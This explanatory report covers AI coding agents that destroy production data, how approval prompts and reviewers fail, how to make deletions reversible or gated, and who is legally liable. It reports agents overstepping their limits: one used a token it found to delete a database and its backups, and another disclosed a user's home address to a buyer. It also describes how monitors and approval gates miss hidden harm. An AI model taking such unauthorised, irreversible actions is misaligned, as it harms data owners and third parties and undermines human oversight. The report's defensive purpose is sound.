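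Elish's argument rests on case histories, so it doesn't measure how often people blame the wrong person. But it implies that a permission prompt can shift blame from the vendor or the employer to the user, which can lower a company's share of the loss, *s*, even when the catch rate, *q*, is close to zero. That company has an incentive to add prompts but little incentive to find out whether anyone reads them.

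### "Allow always"

A user can also approve a whole class of future actions at once, for example by clicking "don't ask again". In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Meta's new AI agent, Muse, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed to sell his keyboard and gave the buyer his home address without his knowledge. Robb was not at home when the buyer came. According to screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, and left without the keyboard at 9:38.

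When Robb set up Muse, he could let it send messages once or always, according to NTV's *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026). He chose always and assumed that Muse would still ask before it accepted an offer. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* adds that the permission covered messages based on a template, which contained the pickup address he had typed in. Meta said it had found no breach of his privacy settings. Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

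Robb gave the permission but did not understand what it allowed, so he and Meta can both be right. There were no later prompts for him to read carefully. According to NTV, Robb later told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked some friends to test it, and he said it still sent the address to five of them.

The financial loss was small, though reports disagree about the price. NDTV Profit gives a listing price of CA$15, while Mint reports that Muse accepted $600 and mentions an error in how the price was displayed. The disclosure is harder to undo, because a stranger now knows the address. The buyer, who had come with his wife and daughter, thought he had been writing to Robb and had no say in the permission. Meta wrote the prompt and was best able to learn that users misread it, yet its first finding was in effect that the user had agreed.

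A standing permission can still be sensible if it is narrow and the action is easy to reverse. Letting an agent run the same test suite every day without asking risks very little. Messages to other people are harder to reverse, and Vorwerck reports that Evan Magnussen, an engineer at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve them.

### What keeps a reviewer's attention

Asking people for approval less often should help, but it is unlikely to be enough. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a tool that approved the routine 90 per cent of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. In the earlier example, if reviewers see only the five risky changes, they need to bear just 1.3 per cent of the loss, rather than a quarter, for careful reading to be worthwhile. But even the freshest testers in Anthropic's experiment missed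 five out of six dangerous commands.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands, judging by the 39 per cent of plans that Claude Code's users reject. They can compare a plan's purpose with what they wanted, which is often impossible with a single command.

The approval request also has to show what the action will do. The best evidence comes from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested machine reviewers on 102 tasks in which a harmless-sounding command ran a tool with destructive code hidden inside. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that saw only the command let harm through in 44.1 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 52.0 per cent of the harmless twins. Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the same reviewer a short report of what had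 changed. With the report, the reviewer let harm through in 1.0 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked none of the twins.

In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a database migration, and the command that performs it also drops three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, but they had replaced Anthropic's classifier with an OpenAI model, so this wasn't a test of the product as sold. A reviewer with the report saw the database shrink from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. Predicting the effects from the code instead reduced harm about as much as the report did, but a reviewer who relied on predictions still blocked 61.8 per cent of the commands' harmless counterparts.

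These reviewers were language models, and a tired engineer might ignore a report as easily as a command. But the twins show that attention alone would not be enough, because even the most careful reader can't distinguish two identical commands. A trial run in a sealed copy of the workspace also can't show every effect. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion to Railway's servers, so a trial run would have shown an attempted connection but not the data loss.

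Railway could have supplied the missing facts by telling Crane in an approval request that the volume held his production database, that deleting it would also delete its backups, and that the newest copy he could reach was three months old. He would very probably have refused if that had been the only approval he was asked for that day.

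## How can a destructive step be blocked or made reversible?

Even a reviewer with all the relevant facts will sometimes approve the wrong deletion, so it makes sense to build a way to undo deletions before building an approval gate. An undo works whether the agent or the reviewer made the mistake, and it needs nobody's attention until something goes wrong.

### What a rollback restores

PostgreSQL can also roll back part of a transaction. A user sets a savepoint inside the transaction and can later discard only the steps that came after it. For example, an agent could copy 100,000 phone numbers into a new table, set a savepoint and then clear the old column. If the copy turned out to be incomplete, the agent could return to the savepoint, which would restore the old column, and then finish the copy.

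PostgreSQL can roll back most changes to a database's structure, so a column dropped inside an open transaction can be restored intact. MySQL commits such changes immediately, so they can't be rolled back. An engineer who learned on one system can misjudge whether the same command can be undone on the other.

Crunchy Data, a PostgreSQL company, shows that a rollback removes a new employee record but doesn't free its ID number, which leaves a harmless gap. A more serious limit is that a company can't hold a transaction open while it waits for approval. Dropping a column locks the table until the transaction ends, so if a reviewer took an hour to respond, nobody else could even read the table during that time.

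Once the drop commits, a rollback can't undo it. Deleting a storage volume doesn't involve a transaction, because the instruction goes to the hosting platform, not to the database. Deleting the volume also deletes the database's log of changes, unless the company keeps copies elsewhere.

### Returning to a chosen moment

That log makes recovery possible after a commit. PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in the log, mainly to repair itself after a crash. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to use the log for backups too. An operator copies the data files, and from then on the server sends each finished piece of the log, normally 16 MB, to separate storage. After an accident, the server can replay those pieces on top of the copied files, stopping just before the mistake.

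The method restores every database on the server together and cannot restore just one table. To recover one dropped column, someone would usually rebuild the old state on a second machine and copy the column across, so that the live system keeps its newer orders. The replay may take a long time if the last full copy is old. On a quiet system, recent transactions can also wait a long time to be archived, because the server sends only finished pieces of the log. The manual suggests forcing a new piece about once a minute.

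Some common precautions protect less than they appear to. PostgreSQL's export command, pg_dump, makes a copy that cannot be brought up to date by replaying the database's log of changes, so a company that relies on nightly exports can lose a day's work. A standby server, which takes over if the main one fails, replays that log continuously, so it will normally repeat a deletion too.

Archiving can also fail silently. If a faulty script reports that it has saved a piece of the log when it hasn't, the server discards its own copy, leaving a gap in the archived log. The manual advises testing the archive before making the first backup. Restoring a database from the archive now and then is a more convincing test.

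Backups need separate credentials as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test and still depend on credentials whose compromise would also destroy it. A simple remedy is to let the production server add files to the backup storage but not delete them. A different account can have permission to delete them, and nobody should store its password on a machine where an agent runs. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so one request deleted both the volume and the backups.

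### Railway's 48-hour delay

A soft delete delays permanent deletion, so a mistake can be undone without the work of a restore. Railway introduced a 48-hour soft delete for whole projects in March 2025, after customers had asked for help with projects that a teammate had deleted by accident (Railway, 2025). It later extended the delay to volumes, but not to deletions made through the API.

This gap had already affected a Railway customer before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) told Railway's support forum that two volumes were attached at the same place and the database wouldn't start. On 13 April, the customer used the API to delete one of them and chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions on the website, where Railway also emails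 a link for restoring the volume. The thread later closed automatically, with no record of whether the data was recovered.

PocketOS lost its database through the same API command eleven days later. The support reply shows that at least one Railway employee already knew that the API lacked the safeguard and that a customer had destroyed production data through it. This weakens the innocent explanation for Railway's delay in fixing the API, though the reply doesn't show that anyone with the authority to change the API had heard about the problem.

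On 1 May, Railway announced that volumes deleted through its API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, a change it made because an agent had deleted a production database (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the window closes. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. In the earlier example, one change in 2,000 goes wrong, an unrecovered deletion costs $200,000 and a recovered one costs $2,000. If people notice 95 per cent of the mistakes in time, the expected loss is about $6 per change, compared with $100 without a soft delete and $1 if they notice every mistake. If more than about 16 per cent went unnoticed, the $15 human review would be worth paying for again.

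Other platforms wait longer before deleting data permanently. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder for a service that develops computer-vision software, with separate permissions for deleting and restoring. Users can also empty the trash immediately, and Railway's project deletion had a similar "force delete" option. Companies need such an option, for instance to erase personal data promptly when a customer asks, but it should require human approval because it is now the step that can't be undone.

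### Effects outside the database

Restoring a backup can't undo a payment, a sent email, a published post or a shipped order. A company can ask for its money back, but the recipient may refuse or have already spent it.

Restoring a database can even repeat these effects. Suppose a company sends invoices at 14:30 and then restores its data to 14:04. The restored database has no record of the invoices, so the billing program may send them again and charge customers twice. Before restarting the program, someone has to compare the database with the payment company's records.

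*Guarded Commits* deals with a related problem, in which a request fails halfway and the software tries again. Its method attaches the same identifier to each attempt so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat, which works only if that system checks the identifier. A company can also hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that it can be cancelled, roughly as a soft delete allows data to be restored. Where a delay isn't practical, the only protection is to stop the action before it happens.

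### Removing a column in stages

Engineers can make a risky migration much safer by putting off the irreversible part. In the phone-number example, the agent had to move 100,000 numbers from an old column to a new table, and a faulty script skipped 3,000 of them. An engineer could divide the work like this:

| Stage | How to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Create the new table | Delete the table, which nothing uses yet |
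| Save every new or changed number in both places | Stop saving to the new table |
| Copy the older numbers and compare the results | Empty the new table, correct the script and start again |
| Read from the new table but keep saving to both | Read from the old column again, which is still up to date |
| Stop using the old column and rename it | Restore the name and copy back any numbers changed since |
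| Remove the old column | Recover it from a backup |

The application should start saving to both places before the copying begins. Otherwise, the new copy would miss any number that a customer changed between the two steps. The comparison in the third stage should list every customer whose number is missing or different, since equal totals could hide errors that cancel out. In this case, it would list the 3,000 skipped numbers while the originals were still in use.

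Renaming the column is an easy way to test whether anything still depends on it. A forgotten program will fail with an error, and an engineer can restore the name in seconds. The company might wait a month after the rename to catch programs that run only at the end of a billing period.

A reversible step can still cause an outage. *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), from PostgresAI, which sells database tools, describes how a change to a table can get stuck behind a slow report. Every later query then queues behind the change, and the service freezes for customers even though no data is lost. Setting a short time limit cancels the stuck command so it can be retried later.

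In another of the company's examples of staging, an engineer wants PostgreSQL to require a country code in every phone number. Adding the rule in one step locks the table while the database checks every existing row. The engineer can instead add it as "not valid", so that it applies only to new and changed rows at first, and then check the old rows with a separate command.

### Putting the gate where the action runs

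If a step cannot be undone, the gate must be able to block it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the action, from a gate that determines what can run next. The difference usually depends on who holds the credential. If the agent has a token that can delete the database, a reviewer's refusal prevents the deletion only if the agent complies.

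*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design assumes that the model may propose anything, so no safeguard relies on the model behaving well. The agent sends every request to a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, which checks who is asking and exactly what the request would do. The exact effect matters because changing the number of running copies of a service may be routine, but changing it to zero shuts the service down.

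Separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials that can change the system, and the agent holds none of them. Kubernetes then applies its own rules to each request, so a mistake in the gateway's rules would not by itself let a deletion through.

The design gives agents less freedom as the stakes rise. They can read from production and propose changes to it without asking. They can change development systems directly, while changes to staging trigger a notification and changes to production need approval. Deletions need approval even in development, and the system blocks them in production. To remove something from production, an agent must propose a change to the configuration files, which a person reviews and merges. The company can later revert that change, but this may only create a new, empty volume, so it still needs a backup to recover the data.

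Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works or how much it slows people down. He names approval fatigue as a remaining risk and notes that rules can be used to forbid known bad requests but not to judge whether a permitted one is wise.

### Limited credentials

A safe token permits only the actions and systems that the task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. PocketOS's token permitted more actions and systems than its task needed, and it was also long-lived. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now offers a connection for coding agents in which the user chooses the permitted projects in a browser, and the tokens expire quickly and aren't stored on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he writes that the connection's fixed set of tools means an agent can't "go rogue".

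Short token lifetimes protect mainly against forgotten tokens. An agent can still do plenty of damage with a token that lasts an hour, but another agent can't find that token in a file six months later and use it. Podala Narasimha also wants each token to identify both the agent and the person it works for, and to allow only actions that both are permitted to take. A junior engineer's agent then couldn't change anything that the engineer couldn't.

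Databases have their own permissions. In PostgreSQL, a user can be allowed to read and edit a table's rows but not to drop the table, which only its owner and a few accounts with greater privileges can do. Giving the agent an account that owns nothing takes a few minutes and blocks the most destructive single commands. An agent whose work requires permission to delete rows could still delete them in bulk.

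### One approval for one action

An approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway computes a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The approval applies only to that fingerprint and only for a limited time. If the agent later asks to delete a different volume, it needs a new approval.

In *Guarded Commits*, a small program called a commit adapter holds the credential for the irreversible action. Before acting, it checks that the approval matches the final version of the work, the rules in force when the process began, and the steps the software took. It accepts each approval only once, and the credential can be a short-lived token that works only for that action. A log entry reading "Alice approved" would not be enough because it doesn't record which version she approved or what she saw.

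The reviewer also needs a dry run, which shows what would change without making the change. Podala Narasimha's gateway shows the exact request and compares the system before and after. Railway's website shows a similar comparison for pending changes. For the last stage of the migration, the dry run should show the age of the latest tested backup beside the two counts of phone numbers.

Companies will want to reuse approvals to save time. *Guarded Commits* tested this on 271,035 records of past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. When the software reused an approval only for an exact match, it skipped 0.9 per cent of the code reviews and hardly ever departed from the human decision. A looser rule let short, apparently low-risk translations through without review, and in about 63 per cent of the extra cases it let through, a person had decided differently. This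 is a reason to be wary of standing permissions that sound narrow, although many of those edits may have been matters of taste.

These tests replayed old records, and the researchers didn't compare their design with an approval system in real use. A valid approval can also be a mistake, and if Alice approves the wrong deletion, the adapter will still carry it out.

### When the answer doesn't control the action

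*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act after an approval and stop after a rejection. The researchers gave three models 100 customer-service tasks each, such as cancelling an order, and ran every task once with an approval and once with a rejection. No agent took a forbidden action after any of the 300 rejections. After seven of the 300 approvals, the agent left approved work unfinished. One model confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order, and others asked again for approval the user had already given. Asking again was sometimes reasonable, as when an exchange turned out to change the price.

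The software around the models caused more trouble. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to resume approved work in 336 of 672 tests, all involving a pause at certain points in a branching task. It respected all 672 rejections. When a user of Google's Agent Development Kit approved two cancellations in one reply, the software carried out only one.

A third framework, Agno, acted on outdated approvals. In the tests, the user approved a bank transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another payment then went through, so the transfer would break the condition, but Agno made the transfer every time. An expiry time on the approval might not have helped, because the balance could change within seconds. The software needs to recheck the condition immediately before it acts.

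Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects online services into automated sequences. Of the 59 workflows they could compare fairly, four carried out the protected action after the user chose "Reject". One sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production, a third published a social media post, and the fourth recorded the item as approved. The services were simulated, so no real customer received anything. All four workflows contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only for its presence would have passed them.

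Four out of 59 is about 7 per cent, but this can't be read as the share of companies with the fault, because Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret and don't know how many businesses use them. A company can easily test for the fault by rejecting a harmless request and then checking the affected system itself, not just the log, to see whether anything happened.

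Unfinished approvals are the safer kind of failure for a deletion, but they are less safe when the approved action is to cancel a payment or restore a backup. They also weaken the incentive to keep the gate. If lost approvals made people review each change twice on average, the $15 review in the earlier example would cost $30. A deployer would then have to bear more than a third of the loss, rather than more than a sixth, to gain from the gate.

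### Separating the roles

Companies have long separated the person who requests a payment from the person who approves it, so that one mistake or one dishonest employee isn't enough to cause an improper payment. PostgresAI applies the same principle by dividing database changes among three roles. An "Analyst" model investigates a problem and proposes a change. An "Actor", which is ordinary software rather than a language model, is the only role that can write to production, and it first tries the change on a copy of the database. An "Auditor", a separate model, then reviews the results and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back.

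The company tested this with PGAIBench, a set of tasks on live PostgreSQL systems, each with a main server and a second server that keeps a copy. Models working alone caused 13 harmful incidents. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, yet it restarted the database in all five attempts at one task, violating an unstated requirement. Grok 4.7 removed indexes, which speed up searches, because the main server wasn't using them. The second server was using them, and its queries slowed badly. PostgresAI's examples are outages and slowdowns, not destroyed data.

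PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through the three roles. The trial run and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. These figures are encouraging but weak evidence, partly because PostgresAI sells products for this kind of work. The replay was also retrospective and used the same changes the company had already studied. With only 13 harmful changes, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about two thirds to almost 100 per cent. The 378 others included changes that nobody had classified, so approving them wasn't necessarily correct.

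A trial run can mislead a reviewer if the copy it runs on differs from production. Removing a table takes milliseconds on a copy with 128 rows, but removing a 5.1-terabyte table can stall the second server. One Auditor model, GLM-5.3, approved a change because it finished quickly on a small table, although it would have dangerously locked the production table. Another, Claude Haiku 5.5, reacted to noise in the measurements and blocked almost everything.

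The Auditor is a machine reviewer, so changes get no human approval unless a company adds it for irreversible ones. The person approving those could also see the results of the trial run.

### What a small firm can afford

An outside backup is worth buying even for a deployer that bears very little of the loss. In the earlier example, twenty changes a week would cause an average of $104,000 in losses a year. Suppose a backup costs $240 a year, testing it takes $4,000 of an engineer's time, and it reduces the cost of an accident from $200,000 to $20,000. The backup then prevents $93,600 of expected loss a year, so a deployer that bears more than about 5 per cent of the loss gains by paying for it. The $15 review was worthwhile only for a deployer that bore more than a sixth of the loss. Moral hazard is therefore less likely to stop a company from buying a backup than from keeping a human review,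 though ignorance or procrastination could still prevent the purchase.

A small firm can adopt several other measures in little more than an afternoon: giving the agent a database account that owns no tables, limiting its token to one project, and renaming columns long before removing them. Some software is also free or cheap. hoop.dev's *production access control for ai coding agents on postgres* offers an open-source gateway that the company says adds only a few milliseconds to each request. Xata's *Every AI agent needs a database it can break* claims that 50 working copies of a one-terabyte database need only about 1.05 terabytes in total if each copy changes a thousandth of the data, because the copies share the rest. Both companies are promoting their own products. Copies of production also contain real customer records, so an agent that can't damage the original could still leak those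 records.

Strict separation of roles is harder for a firm with two employees, and few small firms could maintain everything in Podala Narasimha's design. But a founder who works alone can keep the credential for deletions on a separate device and wait until the next morning to use it.

Only the platform can delay deletions in its own API, show what a token permits when a customer creates it, or state in an approval request that a volume holds a production database. Storing deleted data during a delay is cheap. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer says a 116-megabyte volume costs about two cents a month. At that rate, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte database for another 48 hours would cost a little over a dollar. The delay is a bigger problem for customers whose scripts expect deletion to be immediate, and a platform could give them a separate permission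 to skip it.

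## Who is legally liable for the loss?

When a company leaves out a cheap precaution and a database is lost, the people harmed may try to make the company pay. Suppose a software firm keeps booking records for 50 small businesses. Its coding agent finds a token in a file and uses it to delete the production database and the backups at the hosting platform. The total loss is $200,000, as in the earlier examples. The firm spends $50,000 rebuilding what it can, and each customer loses $3,000 in missed bookings and extra work.

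The published accounts of the PocketOS, SaaStr and DataTalks.Club deletions mention no lawsuit, although Crane consulted lawyers. Any answer therefore has to come from contracts and from general legal rules that mostly predate AI agents.

### What the vendors' contracts exclude

Under Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* for business customers, a customer that turns on automatic execution, which lets the agent run code without anyone reviewing it, assumes all the risk, including the risk of data loss. As between the customer and Anysphere, Cursor's maker, the customer therefore bears the whole loss.

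If the firm had left approval requests on and Cursor ignored them, this clause would not protect Anysphere. The firm could also rely on Anysphere's promise that the product will work substantially as documented, since Crane quotes documentation about guardrails against destructive commands. But even if the firm proved a breach, it might recover very little. The agreement excludes liability for lost data, whether the loss is direct or indirect, and caps other liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Under the agreement, gross negligence removes the cap but not the exclusion for lost data.

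The agreement is undated, but it names SpaceXAI as an affiliate. Cursor joined SpaceX after the PocketOS deletion, so PocketOS probably accepted an earlier version.

Customers without a business agreement fall under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, which have the same clause on automatic execution. They cap Cursor's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a developer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. The clause that makes users bear all the risks of the AI's suggestions dates from 19 June 2025, according to Schneider's *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025). The current terms are dated 3 September 2026, according to *User Responsibility for AI Suggestion Accuracy* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) rates that month's changes as minor.

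The firm may have no contract with Anthropic, the model's maker, because it bought access through Cursor. If it had bought access directly, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* would apply. These make the customer responsible for judging where human review is appropriate. They also exclude indirect and consequential damages, and list lost data as an example. A lawyer could argue that a deleted database is a direct loss and so isn't excluded, but the terms would still cap damages at twelve months' fees, even for negligence and strict product liability.

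Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all of an agent's "Actions", which they define to include data processing and changes to software.

Hosts take a similar approach. Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), the customer is liable for all use of the access Railway gives it, which probably includes an agent's use of a token it found. The customer must also keep its own backups. Railway excludes liability for the loss or recovery of data, but unlike Cursor, it lifts this exclusion and its liability cap in cases of gross negligence.

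| Contract | Version | Lost data | Cap on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, business agreement | Undated, names SpaceXAI | No liability, even for direct loss | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Cursor, general terms | Latest revision 3 September 2026 | User bears the risk of automatic execution | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas | No liability for indirect loss | 12 months' fees |
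| Railway, enterprise agreement | 29 January 2026 | No liability, except for fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, with the same exceptions |

A small firm may not have an enterprise agreement with its host. Railway's *Terms of Service*, which cover its cheaper plans, also cap damages and require disputes to go to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Replit introduced compulsory individual arbitration on 5 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas. A claim over a deleted database could therefore end without a public judgment, so customers may have brought claims even if no cases have been reported.

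If the firm pays Cursor $4,800 a year and Railway $6,000, the two caps add up to $10,800, or 5.4 per cent of the loss. The firm may recover less, because the caps apply only to losses that the contracts don't exclude.

Under the contracts, the firm also has to handle its customers' claims without help from its vendors. Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway each promise to defend a business customer only against outsiders' intellectual property claims. If the 50 businesses sued Railway and the claim resulted from the firm's negligence, Railway's enterprise agreement would require the firm to reimburse Railway, and the agreement's liability cap would not limit that duty. The firm probably caps its own liability to its customers too. If each customer pays it $1,200 a year and the cap is a year's fees, a customer that lost $3,000 could recover at most $1,200.

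Courts don't enforce every such clause. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that an agreement generally can't release a party in advance from liability for gross negligence, which it described as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary care. Railway's critics could point out that its support staff knew of a similar loss before the PocketOS deletion. Railway could answer that its documentation had warned customers. A court might find Railway's conduct careless, but it would be much harder to find it an extreme departure from ordinary care.

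### When leaving out a gate is negligent

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Nearly the same rule determines when an approval gate is worth having. Hand's test counts the whole loss, including losses to others, so a firm can't defend itself by showing that the gate would have cost more than the firm itself could expect to save.

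By this standard, skipping the $15 review in the earlier example is careless if the reviewer is good, but reasonable if the reviewer would stop only 13.6 per cent of harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did. Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they do ask what the precaution would have cost and how well it would have worked.

The catch rate matters again when the customers have to prove causation, because they normally have to show that a gate would more likely than not have prevented the deletion. Citing Anthropic's experiment, a defendant could argue that its own engineer would probably have approved the command. The customers would need evidence about this particular request, for example that it would have named the production database and arrived on a quiet afternoon. They could more easily prove that a narrower token or an outside backup would have saved the data, because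 neither depends on anyone paying attention.

A firm that ignored a warning will find it harder to claim that the accident was unforeseeable. Replit tells users that approving an agent's sensitive actions is their job and asks for "a real review, not a click-through". A claimant could cite this, along with similar advice from Anthropic, Singapore and Australia, to show what a careful firm would do.

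The firm also cannot rely on the fact that many others skip approval. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A vendor that warns its users can still be liable. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, which many American courts follow, doesn't treat a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. A vendor would have a weak defence if its only safeguard were advice to read the prompts and it had published evidence that people miss most of the dangerous ones.

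If the firm sues a vendor in negligence, the vendor will blame the firm for leaving the token in a file. Most American courts then divide responsibility by percentages, a rule known as comparative fault, but states differ in how those percentages affect recovery. If a court found the firm 60 per cent responsible for its own $50,000 loss, the firm could still claim $20,000 under California law but nothing under Texas law, which bars recovery by a claimant that is more than half responsible. Railway's enterprise agreement applies California law and Cursor's applies Texas law, so the choice of law could decide the case before the court considers the liability caps.

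The engineer who switched off the approval requests is unlikely to end up paying compensation. An employer is normally liable for careless acts that employees commit in the course of their work, and California also requires employers to cover most losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. The 50 businesses would therefore sue the firm, and they could base their claim on an employee's carelessness without needing a legal theory about the AI.

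### Why careless deletion may still go uncompensated

Most American courts don't award negligence damages for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost trade after a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of residents from their homes. The court worried that claims for lost income would have no clear limit. A host that deletes one company's database could likewise face claims from that company's customers, then from people who had booked with those customers, then from hotels those people never reached.

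One exception is *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), in which the same court let a restaurant sue a builder who had taken too long to renovate its premises, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. Delay would obviously harm the restaurant, and the work was partly for its benefit. The 50 businesses could try to argue that a hosting company is in a similar position, but this would be difficult because the host provides a standard service to everyone and may never have heard of them.

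The rule affects the firm differently because the firm has a contract with the host. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue in negligence for purely economic losses arising from his mortgage contract, so the firm would probably have to accept the terms of its own contract.

The rule would matter less if lost data counted as damaged property, but courts disagree on whether it does. In a 2000 dispute between the distributor Ingram Micro and its insurer, a federal court in Arizona treated computers that had lost their programmed settings in a power cut as physically damaged. Three years later, a federal appeals court ruled in a case between America Online and its insurer that software and data were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what a negligent host owes.

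### Why nobody can sue the agent

An AI agent has no legal personality and owns nothing, so it can't be a defendant. A company may still try to blame it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died relied on the airline chatbot's answer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the discount and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the man about C$812, including interest and fees.

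The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also concerned a false statement to a customer rather than a deletion. Even so, a court would probably reject the airline's excuse if a software firm made it.

The law has two ways to attribute an AI agent's act to its deployer. A court can treat the software as a tool through which the deployer acted, like a script. Or it can apply the rules for human agents, under which a principal may be liable for what its agent does. Gabison and Xian point out that the second approach is a poor fit, because an agency relationship requires both sides to agree and a language model can't give meaningful consent. Treating the software as a tool avoids this problem because it doesn't require the software's consent.

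The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it. A person who makes certain mistakes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid their effects if the agent gave no opportunity to correct them, but the Act offers no similar relief to a deployer whose own agent made the mistake. The Act covers transactions, so it doesn't directly decide who is liable for a deletion, but a host that received a valid token with the command could cite it to argue that the command was the customer's.

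California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute allows other defences, so Anysphere could still argue that the firm's token caused the loss, and the firm could still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen it. AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who would otherwise have owed nothing, and it doesn't remove the economic loss rule.

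### Product liability and the limits of the new European rules

Under product liability, a claimant may not have to prove carelessness. As Gabison and Xian explain, American law recognises defects in a product's design, manufacture and warnings, and an injured person can claim against any company in the supply chain. For a defective design, many courts ask whether a safer alternative existed, which makes the test similar to the one for negligence. Railway's API is a good example, because the company's website already used the safer alternative, a 48-hour delay.

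The software firm would face two obstacles in a product liability claim. Gabison and Xian note that software resembles both a product and a service, and harm from a service normally falls under negligence. The economic loss rule also limits product claims, so the firm would again have to persuade a court that its data was property.

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage. A manufacturer can't use its contract to exclude or limit this liability, so the caps described above would not apply to a valid claim.

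But the directive covers only data that isn't used for professional purposes, and under its recitals even partly professional use rules out protection. Only natural persons can claim. The software firm and its 50 customers therefore get nothing from it. Someone whose agent wiped private family photographs might succeed if the agent was defective and the photographs couldn't be recovered at no cost. Under the recitals, losing data that can be recovered at no cost doesn't automatically count as a material loss.

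Some cases, such as Grigorev's, will be harder to classify. His database held students' coursework, which was personal to many of them, but his business also used it to run its courses. On a strict reading, this professional use would probably exclude the students' claims.

### Oversight and lost personal data

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Providers must design their systems to allow this and to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These requirements come closer than the contracts do to a legal duty to keep a working approval step, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the safety of critical infrastructure. An agent that maintains a car rental database is normally outside these categories.

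Even for high-risk systems, the duty hasn't begun to apply. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act relies on regulators and fines and gives the victim of a deletion no separate claim for damages. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned its proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI.

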